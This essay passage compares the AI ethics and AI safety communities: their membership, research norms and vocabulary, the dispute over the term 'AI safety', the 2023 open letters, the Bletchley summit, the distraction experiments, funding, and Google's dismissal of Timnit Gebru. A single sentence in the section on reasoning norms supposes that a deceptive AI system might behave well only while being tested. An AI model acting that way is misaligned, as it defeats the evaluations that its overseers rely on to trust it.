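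Newcomers to AI ethics publish mainly through peer review, and *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics* (2022) treats the papers at FAccT and AIES as a record of what the community accepts as ethics research. The mix of disciplines makes reviewing difficult. Respondents to the survey by Laufer and colleagues rated FAccT 3.95 out of 5 for exposing its members to other fields, but only 3.11 for the effect of its mix of reviewers on the quality of peer review. Some also worried that being associated with FAccT could be risky for junior researchers. Raman and colleagues thought that more conventional research would have improved their own chances of getting an academic job in computer science. In AI safety, by contrast, a newcomer's work is often judged by the people who are hiring.

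Affinity groups help with some of these difficulties. Black in AI, LatinX in AI, Women in Machine Learning and Queer in AI support people from particular backgrounds throughout AI, and have also given ethics research a place at large machine learning conferences. *Queer In AI* (Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues, 2023), written from inside one of these groups, reports that the group grew from an informal meeting at a conference in 2017 to about 870 members. Of the 252 people who answered its 2021–22 survey, 74% said that a lack of role models had been an obstacle to a career in AI, and 77% said the same about a lack of community. People who join such a group are probably more likely than others to have lacked role models and community.

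Queer in AI also helps pay for graduate school applications, which can cost more than $1,000 in fees and tests. It spent about $128,000 over three academic years, the last of them incomplete, to help 160 applicants. Those who answered a follow-up survey said the money let them apply to around six more programmes on average. The group asks for little paperwork, partly because some applicants fear that proving their need would reveal their sexuality or gender identity. MATS looks for people who are already interested in AI safety, whereas Queer in AI starts with people who face particular obstacles and leaves them free to work on whatever they like. Some discover AI ethics through friends they make in the group.

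### How experience of harm became expertise

When AI conferences went online during the pandemic, some registration systems required legal names, which could expose transgender people by displaying names they no longer used. Some chat software blocked the words "queer" and "lesbian". Ovalle and colleagues report that Queer in AI's organisers noticed these failures, worked with conferences to correct them and wrote a guide for other organisers. The people affected were the most likely to notice such problems, though others could understand them once they were pointed out.

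*Rebuilding Trust* (2021) argues more generally that a community of queer scientists provides a basis for expert criticism of AI systems. Philosophical support for this argument comes from feminist standpoint theory, which holds that people in marginalized positions can see things about power that others miss. Raman and colleagues used the theory to justify treating their own experiences as data, and analysed 16 hours of recorded conversations among themselves. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) finds that "lived experience", including experience of homelessness, is treated as a form of expertise in research on transparency. Some researchers go further and decide what to study, and how, together with the people affected.

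Someone's experience of a harm is strong evidence that the harm happens and often reveals how. It is weaker evidence of how many others suffer it or which remedy would work, and it provides little evidence about disasters that haven't happened yet, which are the main concern of AI safety. Raman and colleagues argue that even AI ethics still gives less credit to work based on lived experience, often done by people from minoritized groups, than to quantitative work.

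### Tint's explanations for who joins

Tint found that the share of women was about twice as high in ethics research as in other research on language technology, and offers several reasons for the difference. Most of the facts Tint cites are about science in general, and applying them to ethics research is usually conjecture.

| Proposed cause | What earlier studies support | What Tint infers |
|---|---|---|
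| Self-selection | No study cited | People whom the lack of diversity hurts most are keenest to study fairness |
| Welcoming climate | Women and marginalized researchers face higher barriers in science and engineering | Fairness research may be friendlier, so more of them join and make it friendlier still |
| Role models | Students look to people like themselves when choosing a field | Women already in fairness research may attract more women |
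| Homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people | Academics can favour students from groups like their own | Male professors may keep other topics male |
| Company money | Papers with company funding discuss harms more often, and leading women are more prominent at large companies than at universities | Companies may draw women towards fairness research |
| Language barriers | As few as seven languages have wide support in datasets and models | Speakers of other languages may move into work on linguistic diversity |

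Tint concedes that the idea about company money needs more direct research. The feedback loops do too, because Tint's counts show where researchers ended up but not how they got there. Some of the counts also fit the explanations badly. Women were as common among the top authors on question answering as on bias, so a topic can attract women without being about fairness. Researchers in Asia were scarcer in the ethics lists than in the others, though the language explanation might suggest the opposite. This doesn't settle the question, because the lists record where people work, not which languages they speak.

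Barriers in technical fields can also push women away from work that resembles ethics. A woman in a highly theoretical research group told Bo et al. that she avoided studies with human participants because her colleagues would think she was there only to do "woman research". The role-model explanation has a similar problem in AI safety, where women's share of MATS applicants has risen despite the shortage of women among MATS mentors. This suggests that role models are not decisive.

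### How members learn to argue

People in AI safety learn to reason from the worst case. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, explains that a success rate of 99.9% would be excellent in most AI research, but that in alignment the remaining 0.1% could hide a catastrophe. Even a good test result may not be reassuring, since a deceptive system might behave well only during tests. The habit of reasoning about machines that don't exist yet is much older than the community. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines could dominate people if the machines kept becoming more efficient.

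AI ethics researchers also distrust averages. In the data-cleaning exercise, the rare cases were patients, and deleting them made the model look better. Someone trained in AI safety might ask how the model would handle unusual cases, while the three students asked who those cases were and who had decided they didn't matter. A careful audit of the model would need to answer both questions.

The two communities often use different words for related problems. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) pairs "transparency" in ethics with "interpretability" in safety, since both concern systems whose workings are hard to see. It also pairs "accountability" with "scalable oversight", since both concern human supervision. Roytburg and Miller think safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it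 as a problem of justice.

Laufer and colleagues searched FAccT papers for words from a dictionary of moral terms and found 48,473 occurrences. More than half were in the fairness category, which includes "bias" and "discrimination", and about 17% were in the care and harm category. The emphasis on fairness is to be expected at a conference with "fairness" in its name, and without the same count for safety papers it is hard to say how much the two communities' moral vocabularies differ.

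Each community also has its own signs of competence. In AI safety, these are a good forecasting record, forum posts that trusted members admire, and experiments on the newest models, among others. Those in AI ethics include peer-reviewed papers, knowledge of a relevant discipline, and close work with the people a system affects. Bo and colleagues found a related difference when they asked researchers to rate methods for studying four AI risks. Sociotechnical researchers, who study technology together with its social setting, preferred methods that involve human participants. Technical researchers had a weaker preference for these methods, and across the sample the preference was weaker for future harms. Cost may be part of the reason for the difference. One interviewee had needed about $300,000 for a study with human participants, while another said a computational paper cost under $1,000.

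These signs can mislead. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that nine discussed their limitations seriously, but none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim. Navaie coded this small sample alone, and the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%, though even that would be low for a field so concerned with rare failures. At FAccT, Laufer and colleagues heard the opposite complaint, that members had become better at criticising than at building. One respondent was shocked to hear people speak of engineers with "true disdain".

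### Gatekeeping, self-selection and academia's rejection

Some critics say that AI safety's ties to effective altruism and rationalism shut out people who don't belong to those circles. The best evidence is that hiring and access to the Alignment Forum depend partly on whom people know. People's friends tend to resemble them, so both practices help preserve the community's existing mix of race and gender, even though neither explicitly considers them. Formal admissions look fairer, at least for gender, since men and women who apply to MATS meet the mentors' standard at almost the same rate.

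Figures on applicants leave out everyone who never applied. Transformer notes that LessWrong, besides its detailed discussions of alignment, has hosted posts on "techno-eugenics". A Black student who comes across them may decide to work somewhere else, and an engineer who hears engineers insulted at FAccT may do the same. Nobody rejected either of them, so their departures look like self-selection, but existing members helped cause them. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to follow people from their first interest in AI's harms and ask those who left why.

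People in the AI safety community say they built their own institutions because academia rejected them first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Universities and federal funding agencies showed little interest, so people who thought the danger was urgent had good reason to create their own training, grants and places to publish.

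This account of how the separate institutions began is fair, and it resembles the one Raman and colleagues give. They too felt that computer science had no place for their questions, and turned to law, education and disability studies for help. People in both communities can therefore see themselves as outsiders whom the mainstream ignored, which may make it harder for them to notice when they exclude others.

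Rejection is a weaker explanation for the separation today. Saphra calls alignment a "super, super hot topic" among students, and university departments have begun to welcome it. When Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual machine learning venues, they gave reasons other than prejudice. They said everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, and they were too busy. One interviewee in the study by Bo and colleagues thought there was probably some prejudice in the other direction, because people in AI safety believe much of the good research has come from outside traditional academia.

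The separation also harms the research. Specialists in language technology complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore the established literature and rediscover old methods. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, calls the surge of interest in the subject misguided and blames the enthusiasm of Anthropic's leaders and associated grant-makers. Grants alone can't explain the surge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, and about 37 times as much scientific attention as that sum would predict. In a 2024 paper, Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe observed that some language researchers had taken up the subject because students wanted supervisors for it and funders wanted people to give grants to.

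## How the two communities compete to define responsible AI

Since 2023, the two communities have competed over the name "AI safety", press coverage, seats at policy meetings and funding. People in each have complained that they lose out when the other gains. Experiments with the public give this complaint little support, but they can't show who loses when a government has four discussion sessions to fill or a foundation has a fixed budget.

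### Who owns the word "safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the name of a field is worth disputing because the field's boundaries affect what its researchers read, who works with whom, and whom politicians consult as experts.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini start from a definition they call the "Safety Conception", under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This is close to the ordinary meaning of "safety", and it covers biased algorithms, privacy breaches and misinformation as well as bioterrorism and rogue AI. Many safety researchers would probably accept it if asked. But in practice, they find, the field often works with a narrower idea, which they call the "Catastrophic Conception". The AI Alignment Forum's main stated reason for existing, for example, is that powerful misaligned AI may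 be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge the two definitions by whether they explain why the field's main projects belong together and whether they help reduce harm. On the first test, they point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods apply to harms of every size. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained similar text. A definition limited to catastrophes would separate these problems even though they have the same cause.

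For the second test, they imagine two research communities. One favours whatever work does most to reduce harm, and the other considers only catastrophic harm from future systems. They expect the first to prevent more harm because it rules nothing out in advance. They also describe how the narrow definition keeps people out. Two teams could run similar experiments on a current model, but only the team that linked its results to future systems would count as doing safety research. Researchers who already accept the narrow definition are the most likely to make that link.

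This is a good argument against excluding research by definition, but it doesn't settle the main disagreement. The first community does better because Harding and Kirk-Giannini stipulate that it chooses projects by how much harm they would prevent, and the AI ethics and AI safety communities disagree about how much harm different projects would prevent. Someone who thinks extinction is a serious possibility could accept the broad definition and still spend most of the money on preventing extinction. Harding and Kirk-Giannini concede this, although they suspect that work on catastrophes would not rank highest.

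The broad definition also omits some of what AI ethics researchers care about. Questions about legitimacy, such as who has the right to let a machine decide a benefits claim, aren't only about harm, since they would remain even if the machine decided every claim correctly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept that much of this work falls outside AI safety. An ethics researcher who adopts the name "AI safety" under their definition therefore gains recognition for studying bias but not for studying legitimacy.

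In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, published "AI Safety on Whose Terms?" in the journal *Science*. Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they opposed a narrow technical approach and wanted more research on AI systems together with the society around them. They argued that making advanced AI safe includes protecting human rights, social justice and democracy. Engineers are the natural authorities on safety if it is a technical property of a model, but on Lazar and Nelson's account, sociologists and lawyers have an equal claim to expertise. Data & Society, a research institute that studies technology's social effects, adds in its reading list *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* that safety engineers have long studied machines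 and institutions together. Ethics researchers can therefore present the broad meaning of safety as the older one.

Some prominent people in AI safety instead want different problems to have different names. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky said that preventing AI from killing everyone and making banks' AI lend fairly are different problems and need different names. He also guessed that people who work on bias were trying to broaden every term for preventing extinction in order to end that work. Anthony Aguirre, executive director of the Future of Life Institute, suggested more mildly that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

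Albergotti shares their view and compares AI safety to the US workplace safety agency, which would struggle if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers and cut carbon emissions. The comparison supports giving different problems to different specialists. It doesn't show which specialists should keep the word "safety", which matters when governments are naming institutes after it.

Both camps appeal to the history of the term "AI safety". According to Albergotti, for most of a decade only a small group worried about catastrophe used it, while people studying bias considered themselves a separate field. Nelson told Albergotti that academics and companies' trust and safety teams had used a broad definition from the start, and that Britain's government had recently tried to narrow it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence partly supports both accounts. They think the catastrophic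 meaning is as old as the phrase, but the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set much of the early technical agenda was about accidents caused by badly designed real-world systems.

The safety community has also changed its vocabulary. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an account from within that community, describes how some members began using "alignment" specifically for the problem of stopping a superintelligent system from going rogue. "AI safety" has since become shorthand for existential safety again, though it also covers a wider range of problems.

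Tech Policy Press calls AI safety a "boundary object", meaning something that different groups can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, for example, used "safe" for matters as different as civil rights and biosecurity. This ambiguity causes trouble when someone has to write a test for safety. The White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights treated discrimination as a safety problem, whereas SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could pass a test based on either one and fail a test based on the other.

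### The letters of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (22 March 2023) made the division widely known. It mentioned propaganda and job losses before nonhuman minds that might replace humanity. Besides a pause, it called for independent audits, watermarks to identify AI-generated material, liability for harm, and public funding for "technical AI safety research" but not for research on fairness.

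The letter's first sentence claimed that AI systems with "human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. The first work it cited was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 FAccT paper about large language models and one of the best-known works in AI ethics. Nine days after the letter, the paper's four listed authors, Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, objected in a public statement. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded, published it as the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, and Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* quotes it at length. The four supported watermarking, which they had proposed in 2021, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's good ideas. They wanted attention on companies that exploit workers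 and concentrate power, and called for regulation centred on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said the letter took questionable ideas for granted and so asserted "a set of priorities and a narrative on AI" that benefited the institute's supporters. The letter also cited a paper on AI and existential risk co-written by the computer scientist Shiri Dori-Hacohen, which argued that present-day AI could already make climate change and nuclear war harder to prevent. Dori-Hacohen agreed with parts of the letter but objected to its use of the paper, since AI doesn't need human-level intelligence to worsen those dangers. Some of the letter's critics, then, accepted that AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe but disagreed with the letter about how.

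Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, replied that citing people means only that they endorse the sentence in question, not the whole letter. This was a poor defence in the case of Stochastic Parrots, because the sentence citing it contained the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which its authors rejected. AI has become far more capable since, so the phrase is easier to defend now, but in 2023 the institute was citing them in support of a claim they disputed.

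The Future of Life Institute had a better answer to the charge that it ignored present harms. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among harms that already deserved work, and mentioned its support for the European Union's AI Act. The institute said present and future problems were not mutually exclusive. But according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued that the letter proposed nothing to reduce today's harms, such as careless misinformation and the unpaid use of artists' work. They were right about the pause but too harsh on the letter as a whole, which also included proposals on watermarks and liability.

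The next statement, which the Center for AI Safety published on 30 May, was a single sentence, too short to include such a list. It said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said that people found it hard to voice concerns about the most severe risks. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks that the world was also dealing with, but few readers of the statement would have seen the press release.

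A response published the next day, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority? (2023)*, argued that global priorities should be urgent as well as important, and that a pandemic, the war in Ukraine and climate change were already pressing. It also warned that the regulations AI executives wanted would strengthen the executives' own position. Other critics attacked the signatories' motives more directly.

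In June the AI ethics community issued its own statement. FAccT's executive committee and members of the FAccT community wrote that their research had "long anticipated" the harms of AI systems at every level of capability. They said policymakers already had the tools to make technology safer and should use them. In Andrew Abbott's terms, they were claiming jurisdiction over the work because they had been doing it for years. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* contrasted the statement with the two earlier ones and counted more than 150 signatories, a number that later passed 250.

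But people from both communities signed the FAccT statement. The signatories included Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, as well as Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, the alignment researcher David Krueger, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist known for warnings about uncontrollable AI. The statement did not mention extinction, so people could sign it without taking a position on that risk. Nelson, another signatory, shared the view of a policy working group that present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" both deserved urgent attention.

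### How the press ranked the risks

Several publications told readers which danger should come first. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on public discussion of risk, quotes a June 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called frightening stories about existential risk unconstructive. A week later, the *Washington Post* described existential risk as purely hypothetical. Alex Hanna and Emily Bender wrote in *Scientific American* that wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography were the real threat. The columnist in Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) was also more worried about AI's gradual effects on society, and feared that the extinction statement would feed a moral panic.

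*Big bang, low bar* objects that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Showing that present harms are more certain is therefore not enough to put them first. But the principle doesn't determine how much attention an unlikely disaster deserves, which matters because space for news coverage is limited.

People in AI ethics could still feel that they were losing. Dori-Hacohen complained to Reuters that important harms short of extinction don't get "Hollywood-level attention". Someone in AI safety could point to the editorials and feel the same. A fair test would require counting articles over several years and recording how prominent they were and which experts they quoted.

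### Who was at Bletchley Park

Both communities were represented at the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, contrary to the common impression that only one was. The list of participants included organisations concerned with catastrophic risk, such as the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center and the Future of Life Institute. It also included the AI Now Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are known for work on present harms.

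The agenda was less balanced. Three of the four roundtables on risk concerned misuse of the most advanced models, unpredictable leaps in their abilities, and loss of control. The fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness along with other effects on society. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and job losses. This was a reasonable division of labour for a two-day meeting, provided those other processes had comparable political weight, but few of them brought heads of government and AI executives together.

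More than 100 organisations and individuals objected to the summit in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, a campaign group, coordinated the letter. The signatories said the summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI, and called it a missed opportunity. Their complaint was partly that AI ethics was outnumbered, but inviting equal numbers of researchers from the two communities would still have left out most of these groups.

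Vice President Kamala Harris challenged the summit's priorities in a speech in London on its first day. Speaking of a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with deepfake photographs, Harris asked, "is that not existential for her?", as quoted in Tech Policy Press. Harris urged governments to consider the full range of dangers, from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. This was close to what Lazar and Nelson wanted, but it did not satisfy everyone concerned with present harms. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, complained that the speech still "firmly anchored policymaking to 'safe AI'". Chen was wary of the word "safety", although Data & Society, where Chen was policy director, tried to claim it in a reading list.

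A House of Lords committee later ranked AI risks in a third way. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the committee considered fears that AI threatens human existence exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers. Its near-term security concerns were cyberattacks, child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, which are mostly matters for police and intelligence agencies. The article argues that neither doomsday scenarios nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately describes what AI could do to people in the global South.

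### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Many of these disputes rest on the claim that attention is zero-sum, so people who worry about extinction have less concern left for discrimination. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim on the public in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024.

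Hoes and Gilardi showed one group five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short introduction. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

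The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If concern were zero-sum, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed. The adjusted P value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of hypotheses the researchers tested.

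| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Change after extinction headlines | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

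Six of the seven changes are increases, though only one is statistically clear. The one decrease came in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the expected impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Perhaps reading about extinction made harms such as bias seem less serious by comparison. The larger third study did not find this effect. From its published figures, the true change was probably between a fall of about 0.2 and a rise of about 0.4, which excludes a drop as large as the second study's. The difference might not be pure chance, because the second study included Britons and had each person rate only one statement of each kind. But a consistent distraction effect of any appreciable size should have appeared in both studies.

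Participants in every group in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. The Center for AI Safety's press release had cited a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity's future. The two results are compatible, because people can agree that a danger exists and still worry more about another one.

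In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes concluded that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, went further and took the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The experiments show only that reading a few headlines doesn't make members of the public less worried about present harms shortly afterwards. Months of coverage might have a different effect. Participants could also report more worry about every risk at once, whereas spending more of a fixed budget on one risk leaves less for the others.

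Most critics who talk about distraction are concerned with regulators, journalists and funders, who have to choose between issues. A minister can hold only so many meetings, and a parliament has limited time for new laws. Their choices need not follow public opinion. If they had in 2023, and if the public felt then as it did a few months later, bias, misinformation and job losses would have received more than a share of one roundtable at the Bletchley summit. Critics could therefore be right that the summit was distracted even if they are wrong that the public was.

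However, policy attention to one community's concerns doesn't always come at the expense of the other's. Biden's executive order, issued two days before the summit, covered civil rights, labour disruption and biosecurity. Whether one set of concerns crowds out the other probably depends on the kind of decision, since an order can cover more topics than a summit has time for. Researchers could test this by comparing which experts governments consulted before and after March 2023, to see whether ethics researchers lost meetings or safety researchers only gained them.

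Yudkowsky fears the reverse distraction, that attention to bias will weaken efforts to prevent extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's experiment could help test this, since one group read only about immediate harms, but their article concentrates on the claim that AI ethics researchers make more often, that attention to extinction risk distracts from those harms.

### Money

Nobody appears to have measured both fields' funding by the same method. The available figures cover different funders and periods and use different definitions, so it is easy to pick two that make either community look well funded.

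On the safety side, Coefficient Giving has awarded at least $205 million since January 2024. On the ethics side, the Ford and MacArthur foundations awarded about $6.8 million between 2019 and 2023 to three well-known organisations: the Algorithmic Justice League, DAIR and AI for the People. The thirtyfold difference is not a reliable measure of the funding gap between the communities, because the first figure covers many recipients of one large funder and the second covers three small organisations. In November 2023, ten American foundations also promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms and its use in the public interest. This is close to Coefficient Giving's total, but the foundations gave no timetable, and the figure counts money promised rather than awarded.

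Grants are also a poor measure of total resources. Universities pay many ethics researchers and AI companies pay many safety researchers, so lists of grants omit these salaries. Company reorganisations also complicate the count. Albergotti reports that Google moved 90% of an AI ethics group, the Responsible Innovation Team, into its Trust and Safety team. Someone counting staff could record this as a loss for ethics or a gain for safety, even if everyone kept the same job.

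Changes in funding over time are a better test of whether one community takes money from the other. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years. Its 2021 grant was $570,000 over five years, so the annual amount roughly quadrupled. Ford also gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. These grants suggest that funding for AI ethics did not collapse immediately after the statement. They are weaker evidence about the longer run, because foundations often plan grants many months ahead.

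It also matters whether the complaint is about the amount of funding or the share. After ChatGPT's release, funding for almost everything connected with AI could grow at once. AI ethics could then receive more money each year while its share of the total fell, and people in the field might reasonably feel both better funded and less influential.

### Governments change the vocabulary

In 2025, two governments removed the term "AI safety" from the names of their AI institutes. Britain acted first, renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February. The government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. If both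 statements were accurate, bias had never been a large part of that work, which fits Nelson's earlier complaint that Britain's idea of safety was narrow.

The American change affected more of the two communities' vocabulary. *Wired* reported in March 2025 that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had sent a revised agreement to research partners of its US AI Safety Institute. In an earlier version, NIST had encouraged partners to help find and correct discrimination by AI models. In the new one, it removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". The agreement applied only to partners in one research consortium. In June, the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

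A year earlier, someone who attended a meeting of White House AI advisers had told Albergotti of a worry that "AI safety" would become synonymous with what conservatives called "woke AI". People who had wanted to keep bias out of the definition could see the American instructions as proof they were right. But the instructions also removed "AI fairness", so a separate name did not protect work on discrimination. It is also unclear whether a narrower "AI safety" would have survived under an administration that wanted faster development. Both institutes continued testing for biological and cyber threats, now as a matter of national security.

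## How each side attacked the other's legitimacy in public

After 2020, some members of both communities went beyond competing for panels and grants and argued that the other side had no standing to be heard. The conflict that had done most to unite AI ethics researchers before these attacks was with Google and did not involve AI safety.

### Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote "Stochastic Parrots" with Emily Bender and others. The paper reviewed known problems with large language models, such as the energy needed to train them and the biases in collections of text too big for anyone to check. Simonite (2021), in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, reports that the paper had passed Google's internal review when an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw it or remove her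 name and those of several colleagues. Kacholia also sent Gebru's manager a list of objections, with instructions to read it to her but not hand it over.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and set up a more open process for future research. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once her team was ready. She also emailed a list for women in Google's main AI laboratory, accusing the company of silencing marginalized people. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* quotes her advice to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference". On 2 December Kacholia rejected the offer and ended Gebru's employment at once, saying the email to the list was unsuitable conduct for a manager. Google maintained that Gebru had resigned, but "dismissal" is the better word because Google chose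 the date.

Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why. Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, complained that the paper ignored newer work on reducing language models' energy use. Reviewers for FAccT accepted it anyway, and a missing citation normally leads to a revision. Some employees thought the research came too close to Google's search and advertising business. Others suspected that Google's other responsible AI teams, which worked more closely with its products, felt Gebru's team was intruding on their work. If so, this was a conflict over jurisdiction among responsible AI teams. In February 2021 Google also fired Mitchell, saying she had taken confidential documents out of the company. According to Simonite's sources, she had been retrieving her notes on alleged discrimination.

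The dismissal gave ethics researchers a shared grievance and a way to show loyalty. By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called it "unprecedented research censorship" (MIT Technology Review, 2020). *The AI Index 2021 Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues) lists it among the five AI ethics stories that got the most attention in 2020. FAccT's organisers removed Google as a sponsor, and Luke Stark, who studies AI's social effects, turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. Deborah Raji, a researcher whom Gebru had welcomed into the field, told Simonite that everyone now knew accountability had to come from outside.

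Before this, many ethics researchers saw a job at Google as a way to do good from within. Afterwards, the community valued independence from technology companies more. That probably made AI safety look worse, since many safety researchers worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, or relied on donors who had made their money in technology. Gebru herself drew milder conclusions. She told MIT Technology Review that companies should still employ ethics researchers, with legal protection for those who spoke out, and that academia had the same racism and sexism as industry.

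Gebru had doubts about AI safety before her quarrel with Google. In 2016 she wrote that she wasn't worried about machines taking over the world, but about "groupthink, insularity, and arrogance in the AI community". In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a 2023 conversation with the philosopher Émile Torres, she recalls first hearing the argument for working on extinction risk more than ten years earlier and thinking it ridiculous. The people making it were on the fringe of the field then, so she could avoid them. By 2023 they were "at the forefront of all of the funding", and she felt they were preventing her from doing her job. By her account, her opinion of the argument had hardly changed, but she spoke out when she could no longer avoid them. This fits a contest over resources better than a mere difference of opinion, although it is one person's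 recollection.

### From longtermism to TESCREAL

Torres, a former longtermist who became one of the movement's fiercest critics, published essays against it in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon* in 2021. Torres fears that longtermists could justify neglecting or harming the eight billion people alive now by weighing them against trillions of possible future lives. *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan's reply in *Asterisk*, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, quotes Torres asking what would be "off the table" if the end were paradise.

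In November 2022, shortly after Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange collapsed, Gebru published *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* in Wired. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement with alarming influence. She listed billionaires who had paid for work on preventing an AI apocalypse, and argued that their money had steered the whole field towards products that hurt marginalized people.

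Six weeks later, Nick Bostrom published an email he had sent to a mailing list in the 1990s, after learning that someone was searching its archive for embarrassing material. The list was for extropians, an early group of transhumanists, who want to use technology to extend human abilities far beyond present limits. In the email, Bostrom had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and had used a racial slur. He apologised and called the email disgusting, but left the question of whether genes contribute to differences between groups to people with more relevant knowledge. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Oxford University, his employer, investigated. Bostrom reports that it did not consider him a racist and judged his apology sincere.

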